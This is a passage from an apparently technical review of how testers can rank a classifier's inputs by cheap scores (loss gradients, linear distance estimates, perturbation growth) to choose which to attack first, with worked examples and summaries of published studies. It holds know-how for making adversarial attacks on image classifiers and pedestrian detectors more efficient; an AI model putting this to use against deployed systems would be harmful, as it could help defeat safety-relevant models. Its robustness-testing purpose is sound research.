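By the linear estimate, the confident input is five times closer to the boundary, but its loss-gradient score is more than a million times smaller, so the tester would attack it last. The score is so small because the loss is almost flat at that input, even if the gap falls in a straight line. The model changes its decision when the loss reaches log 2, or 0.69, and linearising the loss would put that point about 3.4 million units away instead of 0.2.

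The loss-gradient score therefore behaves much like confidence when margins are large. Raising a margin from 6 to 20 divides the score by about 1.2 million, and differences in steepness between inputs are unlikely to offset this. The loss-gradient scores for A, B and C are 0.025, 0.38 and 0.08, so B still comes first, but C moves ahead of A.

In *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019) differentiate the probability of the correct class instead of the loss. They warn that small gradients can give a false sense of security against simple attacks. Probabilities flatten out as the loss does, so this score is also about 0.0000002 for the confident input.

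Rounding makes the problem worse, and it also made PGD fail on the earlier classifier with very large logits. In 32-bit arithmetic, the confident input's probability rounds to exactly 1. The predicted class's logit then contributes nothing to the loss gradient, but the rival's logit still does, so the computed gradient can have the wrong direction as well as the wrong size.

A near-zero loss gradient can also correctly indicate that an input is safe. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that in networks trained long past their best test loss, points far from the decision boundary increasingly had vanishing loss gradients, many of them computed as zero. It would be right to test those points last. But the loss gradient alone can't distinguish them from a point like the confident input, which has a large margin but is close to the boundary.

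Rescaling all the logits by the same positive factor changes neither the classifier's decisions nor the linear distance estimate, because the factor cancels. But the rescaling can change the order of the loss-gradient scores. For example, dividing all the logits by 20 changes the confident input's score to 1.34 and the other input's to 0.02, which reverses their order.

A tester whose software exposes only the loss can rescale the logits before taking the gradient. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trace the failure of loss-based attacks to rounding and to numbers too small for the computer to store. To correct this, they rescale the logits at each input according to the gap between the top two, treating that gap as a fixed number when taking the gradient. With two classes, dividing by the gap sets every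 margin to 1, so the loss-gradient score becomes 0.27 divided by the linear distance estimate, and the two scores put the inputs in the same order.

### Input units, the choice of norm and pixel limits

The score has to use the same units as ε. Many image models first rescale each colour channel by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a distance of 0.1 in the rescaled units is only 0.025 on the original scale from 0 to 1. That is within a limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), but comparing 0.1 directly with the limit would wrongly place it outside. This mistake can also change the order of the inputs, but only if the channels have different standard deviations. Treating the rescaling as part of the model and taking the gradient with respect to the original pixels avoids both problems.

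*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm as part of the definition of robustness, so the tester should choose it before scoring. The choice of norm can change which input to test first. Suppose two inputs both have a gap of 1, and the gradients of those gaps are (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1). Under the Euclidean norm, the distances are 0.33 and 0.5, so the first input is more vulnerable. Under the maximum norm, they are 0.33 and 0.25, so the second input is more vulnerable.

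The limit also has to change with the norm. To keep the typical change per pixel the same, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiply the maximum-norm limit by the square root of the number of input values to get a Euclidean limit. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a maximum-norm limit of 8/255 becomes a Euclidean limit of about 1.74.

The formula also leaves out the fixed range of pixel values. A fully white pixel can't get brighter, even if brightening it would affect the classifier most. Suppose a gap of 0.6 falls by 2 per unit increase in one pixel and by 1 per unit increase in another, and the pixels are at 0.9 and 0.5. The unconstrained estimate under the maximum norm is 0.6/3, or 0.2. But the first pixel can rise by only 0.1, which closes 0.2 of the gap. The second pixel must rise by 0.4 to close the rest, so the distance is 0.4, twice the original estimate.

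Hein and Andriushchenko solve this constrained problem exactly for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. For ℓ∞, their method sorts the pixels by how far each can move in the harmful direction, which needs no extra passes through the network. It then increases the permitted change and fixes each pixel as it reaches its limit. DeepFool computes a step without the limits and then clips the pixels back into range, so the step can fall short of the linearised boundary. In the example, clipping would close only 0.4 of the 0.6 gap.

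Sometimes no permitted image reaches the linearised boundary, even with every pixel set to its most harmful extreme. The constrained distance is then infinite and the input goes to the end of the queue, although a permitted image may still reach the actual boundary if it is curved.

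## Measuring how perturbations grow through a classifier's layers

A small perturbation can grow or shrink at every layer of a deep network, but the gradient scores treat the classifier as one step from input to output. The mathematics for measuring growth layer by layer is the same as for Lorenz's error matrices, with layers in place of time steps.

### Turning growth into an exponent

Each layer has its own Jacobian, and multiplying the Jacobians of the first K layers gives a matrix J that describes all of them together. A small perturbation δ of the input becomes approximately Jδ after K layers, and how much it grows depends on its direction. The largest possible growth factor, with lengths measured in the Euclidean norm, is the largest singular value of J, written σ₁. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

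λ = (log σ₁) / K.

If the fastest-growing perturbation becomes eight times as long over three layers, the exponent is (log 8)/3, or 0.69, which corresponds to doubling at each layer. A negative exponent means that every small perturbation ends up smaller than it started.

The logarithm preserves order, and every input passes through the same number of layers, K, so ranking inputs by the exponent gives the same order as ranking them by σ₁, which we call the growth.

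Dividing by depth matters only for comparing networks. In *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, Vock and Meisel (2025) computed the exponent for 80 networks trained on ImageNet. It was positive in all of them, and the networks with exponents closer to zero tended to be more accurate. The exponent can therefore be computed for large networks, but a tester can't use its link with a network's overall accuracy to choose which inputs to attack.

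### Power iteration and what it costs

For a CIFAR-10 image and a hidden layer of 512 neurons, J has about 1.6 million entries. Power iteration finds σ₁ without writing them out. It starts from a random perturbation v of length 1 and repeats two steps:

1. Carry v forward through the linearised network to get u = Jv.
2. Carry u back with a backward pass to get Jᵀu, rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new v.

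Each round stretches the part of v along the fastest-growing direction more than the rest, so v turns towards that direction and the length of Jv approaches σ₁. At the toy classifier's point P, the rows of J are (4, 0) and (2, 1). If v starts as (0, 1), the length of Jv is 1 at first, 4.22 after one round and 4.495 after two, which is within 0.001 of σ₁.

A round of power iteration takes roughly as much computation as one gradient, so a tester who runs ten rounds per input uses about as much as a ten-step attack would, without getting a confirmed failure. In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proved that if the network is linear within ε of the input, a PGD attack that maximises the change in the logits follows the same updates as power iteration, in the limit of large steps. Stopping after one round takes less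 computation, but Roth and colleagues warn that a single round generally gives a poor approximation to the fastest-growing direction.

When the output consists of only a few numbers, a shortcut is to compute all of J with one backward pass per number, so ten logits need ten passes. If the output is a single number, such as the gap between two logits, J has one row and σ₁ is the length of the gradient, which the linear distance estimate already uses.

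Measuring growth at both logits can put the inputs in a very different order. In the toy classifier, this growth is 4.50 at P and 5.70 at both Q and R, so Q comes before P even though P has the smaller input margin. At Q, increasing x₁ raises both logits at the same rate, so the perturbation grows a lot but the gap between the logits doesn't change to first order.

### Ridges near the decision boundary

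Growth could still be a useful score if trained networks stretch perturbations most near the boundary between classes. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in fully connected networks in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, measuring growth at the last hidden layer. In their first task, the inputs had two coordinates and a circle separated the two classes. The exponents were higher along the circle than on either side of it. The network had to give outputs of −1 and +1 to nearby inputs on opposite sides of the circle, so it learned to stretch small differences there.

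The ridges were clearest in narrow, deep networks and faded as the layers became wider. As the width increases without limit at a fixed depth, the growth approaches the same value for every input, so ranking inputs by it becomes pointless. Storm and colleagues suggest that a very wide network can separate the classes in its final layer without ridges in the earlier ones.

A network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, misclassified images with higher exponents more often. An ensemble of ten such networks was also less certain about those images. As an attack changed a 9 into a 4, the exponent started low, rose near the decision boundary and then fell again.

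This is only indirect support for using the method in red-teaming. The errors were ordinary mistakes on unaltered images, and a red-teamer removes misclassified images before ranking. If high exponents coincide with uncertain predictions, ranking by output confidence might give much the same order with far less computation.

### Penalising the exponent during training

In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) study networks whose internal state changes continuously according to a learned differential equation. A residual network, a common design in which each layer adds a correction to its input, approximates such a system in discrete steps. Kuehn and Wöhrer describe the finite-time Lyapunov exponent as a local indicator of adversarial vulnerability because it measures how much a tiny perturbation can grow by the end of the calculation.

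The task was to separate two interlocking crescents of points, known as the two-moons dataset. The ridge of high exponents followed the shape of the decision boundary but did not coincide with it. The exponent measures how perturbations grow only in the network's changing state, while the decision also depends on a final linear layer.

They then penalised high exponents during training. Applying the penalty to the whole calculation lowered the exponents almost equally everywhere but barely changed the classification, because the final layer adjusted to compensate. For example, if the internal states shrink to a tenth of their size and the final layer's weights become ten times larger, every decision stays the same. A model with lower exponents is therefore not necessarily harder to attack.

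Penalising only the first two of ten time units had a clearer effect. The band of low-confidence predictions around the boundary widened, part of the ridge disappeared, and the classifier remained accurate. Kuehn and Wöhrer conclude that the model became more robust, but they base this on maps of confidence and growth rather than attack success rates. A wider band of uncertainty can reduce the classifier's confidence in its mistakes without moving the boundary further from the inputs.

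### The same boundary with three growth patterns

In *Dynamics to decision*, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) derive the conditions under which growth should peak at the boundary. Their simplest case has two equally common classes, each a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction, and a network that has learned the best possible predictions. The boundary lies midway between the centres of the clouds.

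Let r be an input's distance from the boundary, and let α be the distance between the centres divided by the variance of each cloud. The probability of the predicted class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−αr)), and the growth at the probability output is αp(1 − p). This growth is largest on the boundary, where p is one half.

The logit behaves differently. With cross-entropy training, the best logit is αr on the predicted side, so it rises in a straight line and its growth is α everywhere. If the network instead learns labels of −1 and +1 by minimising squared error, its output curves like the probability, and its growth is 2αp(1 − p). The table shows the results for α = 2:

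| Distance from boundary | Probability of predicted class | Growth at probability output | Growth at logit, cross-entropy | Growth at logit, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.035 | 2 | 0.071 |

The three growth columns describe classifiers with the same decision boundary, so each input has the same label and margin in all three. But growth measured at the cross-entropy logit is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by it is arbitrary.

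Growth at the probability output ranks these inputs perfectly, but it depends only on p, so output confidence gives the same order without computing derivatives. The linear distance estimate is better than either because it divides αr by α, which gives the exact distance.

Panahi and colleagues tested the theory for the probability output on a network with four hidden neurons, trained on 20,000 points. Perturbation growth in this network peaked at 0.507, compared with a predicted 0.5.

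### Three classes, and a boundary with less growth

With three classes, growth at the probability output can be lower on the boundary than on either side of it. Panahi and colleagues place the centres of three Gaussian clouds at the corners of an equilateral triangle. On the boundary between two classes, each of the two has probability a, and the third has 1 − 2a. Along this boundary, a ranges from one third, where all three regions meet, towards one half, where the third class's probability approaches zero.

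They proved that growth is at a local maximum across the boundary when a is above about 0.379, and at a local minimum when it is below. Apart from a constant factor, the growth is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p now stands for the list of three probabilities. On the boundary, that eigenvalue equals a. Working it out for two starting points shows the reversal:

| Probabilities on the boundary | Relative growth there | Probabilities after a step straight across | Relative growth there |
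|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.46, 0.25, 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.58, 0.32, 0.10 | 0.42 |

In the first row, the input that has moved away from the boundary gets the higher score. The ranking also fails across rows, where an input with probabilities of 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10 scores 0.42, while an input exactly on the boundary scores 0.35.

The direction of fastest growth still points straight across the boundary in both cases. An attacker could use that direction to perturb an input, even where the amount of growth is a poor guide to choosing inputs.

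### Hidden growth that the decision ignores

Measuring growth at a hidden layer adds another difficulty because the final layer may discard much of that layer's output. Panahi and colleagues give an example with two hidden values, tanh(x₁) and tanh(2(x₁ − 1)). The final layer uses only the first, so the decision changes at x₁ = 0.

The slope of the second value is steepest at x₁ = 1, where it has no effect on the decision. Combining the two slopes gives the hidden growth:

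| Input | Growth in the value the decision uses | Growth in the whole hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, on the boundary | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| x₁ = 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0.42 | 2.04 |

A tester ranking inputs by hidden growth would attack the one at x₁ = 1 before the one at x₁ = 0.1, which is ten times closer to the boundary. The linear distance estimate ranks them correctly because, for this function, it always increases with the true distance, even though it gives 1.81 instead of 1 for the input at x₁ = 1.

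The problem was milder in a trained network. Panahi and colleagues used cross-entropy to train a network with four neurons in each hidden layer on two-moons data. At 924 of 4,813 test points (19.2%), hidden growth was larger than at the nearest point on the boundary. In a separate set of samples taken at chosen distances from the boundary, the share was 44.0%.

These results show that high hidden growth is an unreliable sign that an input is near the boundary, even in a two-dimensional problem that the network classifies with about 97% accuracy. They are not error rates for a ranking, because a tester compares inputs with one another, not with points on the boundary.

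Further training can largely remove the effect. Panahi and colleagues penalized hidden growth that does not affect the final layer's output and growth that does not decline away from the boundary. They also added a term to keep the logits close to their original values. The number of exceptions fell from 924 to 6, and accuracy was 96.96%, compared with 96.94% for ordinary further training. A red-teamer usually has to test the model as it is, so this training is more useful to the model's developer.

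### Choosing where to measure

A tester who wants to predict a label change should measure growth in the gap between two logits, as the linear distance estimate does. Growth in the full set of logits includes changes that don't affect the gap. When the model is confident, growth in the output probabilities has the same weakness as the loss gradient. A ranking by "the Lyapunov exponent" is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports which output was measured and the training loss.

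Hidden growth matters more if someone will retrain the final layer after the test. Panahi and colleagues point out that a small change in that layer's weights can make the decision depend on growth that currently doesn't affect it. The tester can find inputs where this could happen by dividing the growth that affects the decision by the total hidden growth and looking for a low ratio. In the worked example, the ratio is 0.99 on the boundary and 0.21 at x₁ = 1, so the second input is worth checking again after retraining.

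### Evidence from larger networks

The theorems for Gaussian classes assume ideal training, and the trained examples have two inputs and a few neurons per layer. A score that can fail under such favourable conditions needs checking on any real network. Good results in these settings are harder to extend to image classifiers with thousands of inputs and much wider layers.

Some of the ridge pattern appears in larger networks. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, studied a 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. They blended pairs and triples of images and found that the last hidden layer magnified volumes most near the decision boundaries, and that this contrast increased with depth. But volume combines growth in all directions, so it can be large without the fastest-growing direction standing out. The blends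 also cover only thin slices of the input space. A network trained without labels, using SimCLR, showed no clear pattern.

Growth measured at an input may also be a poor predictor of growth a short distance away. Roth and colleagues found that in a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the largest singular value rose as they moved away from the original image. It stayed low in networks trained to resist attack, so a single measurement should be more reliable for those networks.

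Comparisons with actual attacks are mixed, and they concern averages over many inputs. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a related score for how strongly a small change in the input can shift the output probabilities. The score ranked four CIFAR-10 models in the same order as the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard search for small adversarial changes, except for one reversed pair. This agreement did not hold across datasets. For one network design, the average score was 5.95 on medical images and 1.11 on ImageNet, but the attack succeeded on only 37% of the medical images, compared with 95% on ImageNet. None of these experiments ranked the inputs to a single network by growth and then attacked them in that order.

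## How well cheap scores predict successful attacks on classifiers

The most direct test of a score is to rank one network's inputs by it, attack all of them, and see how early in the ranking the vulnerable ones appear. Published studies cover parts of this test, with some comparing a score with measured margins or failure rates and others attacking inputs chosen by score. Most date from before 2025 and used small images and older networks, so their exact figures may not apply to current vision models.

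### Gradients and outputs compared on the same images

Huang and colleagues tested a gradient score and an output-only score on the same inputs. They trained ten networks on each of five image collections and randomly picked 1,000 test images from each collection. For each image, they estimated the share of small changes that would make the network fail.

Their gradient score is the largest single entry in the gradient of the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival. Their output score, called separation, is the distance to the nearest output for an image with a different label. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the failure share, using logarithms of both:

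| Images | Gradient score | Separation score | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.63 | 0.56 | Gradient |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.72 | 0.79 | Neither |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.75 | 0.75 | Neither |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.60 | 0.67 | Separation |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.64 | 0.73 | Separation |

Huang and colleagues point out the two comparisons in which separation did better, but not that the gradient did better on MNIST. Overall, the scores perform similarly, and neither gives a very accurate order. For normally distributed quantities, correlations of 0.56 and 0.79 correspond to Kendall's taus of about 0.38 and 0.58, so a score with a correlation in this range puts between 69% and 79% of pairs in the right order.

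The comparison puts gradients at a slight disadvantage. The changes were limited in the maximum norm, so the matching measure of the gradient is the dual norm, which sums the absolute values of all its entries. The score uses only the largest entry, which underrates images whose gradients are spread over many pixels. It also leaves out the size of the gap, which the linear distance estimate includes.

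Predicting the failure share is also different from predicting attack success. On MNIST, the estimator often could not measure the share because it stops when the share's logarithm reaches −70. Random MNIST images averaged about −65, so most were probably at that floor, where the estimates cannot be used to rank images by vulnerability.

### The logit margin in models trained to resist attack

Ngnawé and colleagues studied the worst case instead, comparing logit margins with input margins estimated by the FAB attack. They call a model margin-consistent if both margins put its inputs in the same order. They tested this on models trained to resist attack, using 10,000 images per model for the two CIFAR collections and 1,000 for ImageNet. The last two columns of the table show how well the logit margin picked out vulnerable images at one fixed limit:

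| Models | Number | Kendall's tau | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm, except the two weakest | 17 | 0.68–0.82 | 0.93–0.98 | 13–33% |
| CIFAR-10, the two weakest | 2 | 0.28 and 0.43 | 0.67 and 0.83 | 83% for both |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm | 13 | 0.74–0.85 | 0.94–0.98 | 12–30% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm | 10 | 0.66–0.80 | 0.96–0.99 | 6–22% |
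| ImageNet, maximum norm | 5 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 | 25–36% |

For most of these models, one forward pass per image gives a good ranking, so a score that also needs a gradient must rank images even better to justify the extra compute. This is the strongest evidence for a low-compute score in any of these studies, because it covers many models and uses the input margin itself as the target.

Red-teamers may get somewhat worse results. The 10,000 images seem to include ones the model already misclassified, and removing these, as a red-teamer should, would probably lower the correlation. Failures were also common, since the models' published accuracies imply that about 27% to 65% of correctly classified CIFAR images were vulnerable at 8/255 in the maximum norm. Where failures are rarer, the same false positive rate would mean that a larger share of the attacks target images that aren't vulnerable.

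The study leaves out ordinarily trained models, on the grounds that input margins may mean little when every image is vulnerable. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, there may be no differences in vulnerability to rank. But a tester using a much smaller limit would still need to choose which images to test first, and these results don't show whether ranking them by logit margin would work well.

### The two models where the logit margin failed

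The two weak models came from Ding and colleagues (2020) and Xu and colleagues (2023), whose training methods are designed to enlarge input margins directly. A model from Ding and colleagues also had the lowest tau of the ten Euclidean-norm models, at 0.66. Such training may weaken the link between the two margins, but three models are too few to establish that.

A tester could not have spotted the problem from robust accuracy. The Xu model's robust accuracy of 64% was the third highest among the 19 CIFAR-10 models in the maximum norm. Ngnawé and colleagues also found no relationship between robust accuracy and margin consistency. The tester therefore has to measure tau by attacking a random sample of inputs. In tests on subsets of up to 500 images, the estimate varied little with sample size, so a few hundred attacks may be enough.

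For the weak models, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict the input margin from the activity in the classifier's last hidden layer. They used 5,000 training images and held back 1,000 of them for validation. Tau rose from 0.28 to 0.57 for the Ding model and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the Xu model. The false positive rate at 95% recall fell from 83% for both models to 51% for the Ding model and 33% for the Xu model.

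This replacement score still needs no gradient when ranking new images, but its training labels come from 5,000 attacks. A tester who can run only 500 attacks could not train it this way. It makes more sense for a developer who will rank many batches of inputs to the same model.

### When a gradient should improve on the logit margin

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the logit margin predicts successful attacks when the network's last hidden layer preserves the distances between inputs, up to a constant factor. The margin would then be about equally steep at every input, at least in directions that lead to the decision boundary, so a gradient would add little information.

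They tested one correction for uneven steepness, dividing each logit gap by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors in the final layer. This gives the distance to the boundary in the last hidden layer. Tau rose by 0.04 for the Ding model and by at most 0.03 for the others. But the weight vectors are the same for every image, so this correction cannot account for differences between images in how strongly the earlier layers respond. Correcting for those differences requires a gradient with respect to the input, which they did not test.

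A simplified calculation shows when that gradient should matter. Suppose the linear distance estimate is exact, so that the input margin equals the logit margin divided by the gradient norm. Suppose also that the logarithms of the logit margin and gradient norm are independent and normally distributed. How well each one ranks inputs on its own then depends only on which varies more:

| Spread of log gradient norms, relative to log logit margins | Tau for the logit margin alone | Tau for the gradient norm alone |
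|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| One half | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Double | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Under these assumptions, the logit margin's typical tau of 0.75 on the CIFAR-10 models would mean that gradient norms vary about 0.4 times as much as logit margins. The tau of 0.28 on the Ding model would mean that gradient norms vary about twice as much as logit margins, so the gradient norm alone would rank that model's inputs better than the logit margin.

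This calculation is only approximate for real networks, because the linear estimate has errors and inputs with large logit margins may also have steep gradients. It still suggests that the first models to try a gradient score on are those where the logit margin performs poorly and gradient norms vary widely.

Neither Huang and colleagues nor Ngnawé and colleagues compared the linear distance estimate, the gradient norm and the logit margin on the same inputs. A tester with a few hundred attacked images can make that comparison by computing all three scores, which takes little extra work.

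### How wrong the distance estimate is for single images

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) checked the linear distance estimate against a more careful search. The search was a modified DeepFool that moves only a quarter of the estimated distance at each step, can step back if it overshoots, and runs for 100 steps. Mouton applied both methods to 500 training images for each of 20 networks, ten from each of two tasks.

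The linear estimate was accurate for images very close to the boundary and less reliable for those farther away. In the first task, which used CIFAR-10, the average estimate was too high for all ten networks. In the other task, the averages were close to those from the search. For individual images, the estimate could be too high or too low.

This pattern of errors is fairly convenient for a red-teamer. Images very close to the boundary, which should be tested first, get roughly the right score. The main danger is that a distant image gets far too low an estimate and takes a vulnerable image's place at the top of the queue.

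Mouton notes that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found severe underestimates of distance for inputs far from the decision boundary in fully connected networks. Such underestimates don't necessarily spoil a ranking, though irregular errors do more damage than consistent ones. If the estimate for every distant input is half the true distance, those inputs stay in the right order among themselves, but some may move ahead of inputs that are actually closer.

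### Choosing images by score and then attacking them

Huang and colleagues also tested whether choosing images in advance makes attacks more successful. They selected 100 images per collection using both the separation score and an estimate of how common similar images are, then compared attacks on these images with attacks on randomly chosen ones. They used two attacks: a ten-step PGD and a coverage-guided search, which adds random noise to try to activate new parts of the network.

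| Images | PGD success, random images | PGD success, selected images | Noise search success, random images | Noise search success, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 42% | 79% | 0.02% | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 100% | 15% | 49% |
| SVHN | 95% | 99% | 1% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 15% | 45% |
| CelebA | 99% | 100% | 8% | 29% |

With PGD, selection made a large difference only on MNIST, because in the other collections the attack succeeded on nearly every randomly chosen image too. Selection helped the weaker search much more, at least tripling its success rate in every collection. A ranking can therefore be valuable for a weak attack and almost useless for a strong one on the same model. These gains can't be attributed to the separation score alone, because the selection also favoured common images.

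The same experiment included DeepGini's uncertainty ranking. The images it chose had about the same average failure share as random ones, or slightly lower. Huang and colleagues explain that DeepGini selects likely misclassifications, which are usually unlike the training data. But this does not explain why the network was no more fragile around images it classifies with low confidence. The result is also hard to reconcile with the success of the logit margin in the study by Ngnawé and colleagues, although the models and targets were different. Confidence may therefore not be a reliable guide on every model.

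An older experiment gave much better results for confidence. In *A Noise-Sensitivity-Analysis-Based Test Prioritization Technique for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ranked images before altering them, using three measures of how evenly the output probabilities were spread: entropy, variance and a weighted sum of the gaps between successive probabilities. They tested two small networks on each of four image collections, and each alteration changed a block of only four pixels.

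For one MNIST network, a tester would try about 909 altered images in random order before one fooled the network, compared with 10 using the weighted-gap ranking. Across all settings, this number fell by 80% to 99.7% according to the paper's results table, although its text gives a range of 30% to 60%.

These figures probably overstate the benefit for red-teaming. When the measure is the number of attempts up to the first success, a ranking can score well with one good choice at the top, even if the rest of the order is poor. If images that the network already misclassified stayed in the ranking, they would tend to come first and count as immediate successes. The four-pixel changes are also a much weaker attack than PGD, and the table from Huang and colleagues shows that selection can help a weak attack far more than a strong one.

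Two later methods use sensitivity to find ordinary mistakes, so their results do not show how well it predicts successful attacks. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, measure how much a network's internal activity changes when they rotate, blur or otherwise alter an image, and they deliberately exclude adversarial attacks. Zheng, Chen and Jin (2023), in *CertPri*, use gradients to estimate how hard it is to move an input towards the centre of its predicted class. An attacker wants to move the input out of that class, and the distance required may be very different.

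### Predicting how long an attack on a pedestrian detector takes

The most recent evidence, from September 2026, is about object detection. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* studies attacks that make a detector miss a person in a street scene. The researchers used YOLOv8s, a 2023 detector, and trained it further on two image datasets, BDD100K and EventPed.

Quad-CLEVER estimates how far an image must change before the detector's confidence in a person falls below the detection threshold. It extends the linear distance estimate with a term for curvature in the gradient direction. An image with several people takes the lowest score among them, because the attack succeeds if the detector misses any one person.

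The researchers attacked each image for up to 500 steps and recorded the first step that succeeded. They then calculated Spearman's correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings match, between the score and the number of steps. For PGD, the correlation was 0.98 on BDD100K and 0.92 on EventPed. For TOG, an attack designed for object detectors, it was 0.61 and 0.70.

The PGD result is impressive, but the attack and the score have a lot in common. PGD's first step follows much the same gradient that the score uses. Its step size was also only 0.005, against a Euclidean limit of 2.0. If every step has that length, as is usual, the number of steps roughly measures distance, which is what the score estimates. TOG has a somewhat different objective, so its lower correlations probably better indicate how the score would perform on an unfamiliar attack.

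For TOG, the score was also least reliable among the easy images, where the number of steps varied most. A red-teamer wants to attack those images first. The study also checked the ranking of the hardest images. On EventPed, the score's hardest fifth shared 73% of its images with PGD's hardest fifth and 65% with TOG's, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This overlap makes the score useful for deciding which images to leave until last.

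Scenes with several people were harder to rank for TOG on BDD100K. The correlation fell from 0.74 with one person in the image to 0.50 with three. The researchers suggest that TOG's progress depends on interactions between the people, which are missing from a score based only on the most vulnerable person. On EventPed, the correlation rose slightly with the number of people.

The study also used the score to divide up a fixed number of attack steps, giving more steps to images it predicted would be difficult. The table shows the change in the percentage of images successfully attacked, compared with two other ways of spending about the same number of steps:

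| Images and attack | Gain over the same allocations shuffled among images | Gain over equal allocations |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, PGD | 5.8 points | 3.5 points |
| BDD100K, TOG | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |
| EventPed, PGD | 1.7 points | −0.4 points |
| EventPed, TOG | 0.1 points | 2.7 points |

Shuffling the allocations changes only how many steps each image gets, so comparing the results with and without shuffling shows how much the ranking helps. The ranking helped on BDD100K but made little difference on EventPed. A high rank correlation may therefore bring only a small practical gain.

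The experiments did not include the linear distance estimate or the detector's confidence as baselines. Confidence alone might have predicted much of the attack effort, since images in which the detector has little confidence that a person is present should be easy to attack. Without those baselines, the results can't show whether the gradient and the curvature term were worth computing.

### Why comparing models does not settle the order of inputs

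Some correlations that seem to support a score come from comparing whole models. Mouton ranked trained networks by their average margin and compared that ranking with their test accuracy. Averaged over eight tasks, the rank correlation (tau) was 0.24 with the linear distance estimate, 0.26 with full-step DeepFool, and 0.19 with quarter-step DeepFool, even though the quarter-step version measures distance more accurately.

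Rough distances may not be good enough for ranking inputs. Mouton averaged the distances over 5,000 images per network, so many individual errors could cancel. Mouton was also predicting accuracy on unaltered images, which may have little to do with distance to the boundary.

*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2018) reports much higher correlations, but they also come from comparing models. The researchers added noise-removing components at up to three points in a small digit classifier. They made adversarial images for the version with all three, then tried them on six other versions. The attacks carried over more often to versions whose gradients were more similar to the original target's, with correlations of at least 0.99 for three kinds of attack. Gradient similarity could therefore help a tester guess which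 versions an existing attack will break, but it does not rank the images, and the result comes from six versions of one network.

A score can even rank models perfectly and get every pair of inputs within them wrong. Suppose a higher score is meant to indicate greater vulnerability, and two models have two inputs each:

| Model | Input | Score | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A | 10 | 0.2 |
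| One | B | 12 | 0.3 |
| Two | C | 2 | 0.6 |
| Two | D | 4 | 0.7 |

Model One has the higher average score and the smaller average margin, so comparing average scores correctly picks out the more vulnerable model. Within each model, though, the input with the higher score has the larger margin, so a tester who started with the higher-scoring input would attack B before A and D before C, which is the wrong order in both cases.

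## Where linear scores mislead, how to detect it, and what to compute instead

A linear score assumes that the slope at the input holds all the way to the decision boundary. The score can mislead if the model curves along the way, if the computed gradient is uninformative, or if the perturbation crosses into a region where the network has different derivatives. A tester can check for these problems on a few hundred inputs before relying on a ranking of thousands.

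### Curvature

Input C, from the earlier example with three inputs, has a logit margin of 0.4 and a gradient norm of 0.2. Its linear distance estimate is therefore 2, which puts it at the end of the queue. Now suppose the gap also curves downwards along the attack direction, with a curvature (second derivative) of size 8. After a step of length t, the gap is

0.4 − 0.2t − 4t².

This reaches zero at t = 0.29. If A and B have no curvature, their distances stay at 0.6 and 0.5, so the input ranked last should be tested first.

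Curvature has such a large effect at C because the gap is almost flat there. By the time the perturbation reaches the boundary, the slope has grown from 0.2 to 2.5. If all three inputs had a curvature of 8, the distances would be 0.50 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.29 for C. The distance is 17% shorter than the linear estimate at A and 85% shorter at C. To judge how much curvature matters, the tester can multiply it by the margin and divide by the square of the slope. This gives 0.48 at A, 4 at B and 80 at C, and the linear estimate is accurate only when the result is far below 1.

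One extra forward pass is enough to measure curvature along the attack direction. After a step of 0.1 from C, linearisation predicts a gap of 0.38, but the actual gap is 0.34. The difference of 0.04 is half the curvature times 0.1², so the curvature is 8. Solving the quadratic then gives a corrected distance.

This correction misses curvature in other directions. At the toy classifier's point Q, the gradient points only along x₂, and the gap falls linearly as x₂ rises. The extra forward pass would therefore show no error, even though the linear estimate there is far too high. A second gradient at a nearby point with a different x₁ would reveal the curvature in x₁, because the slope in x₁ is no longer zero there.

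### Four sources of gradient masking

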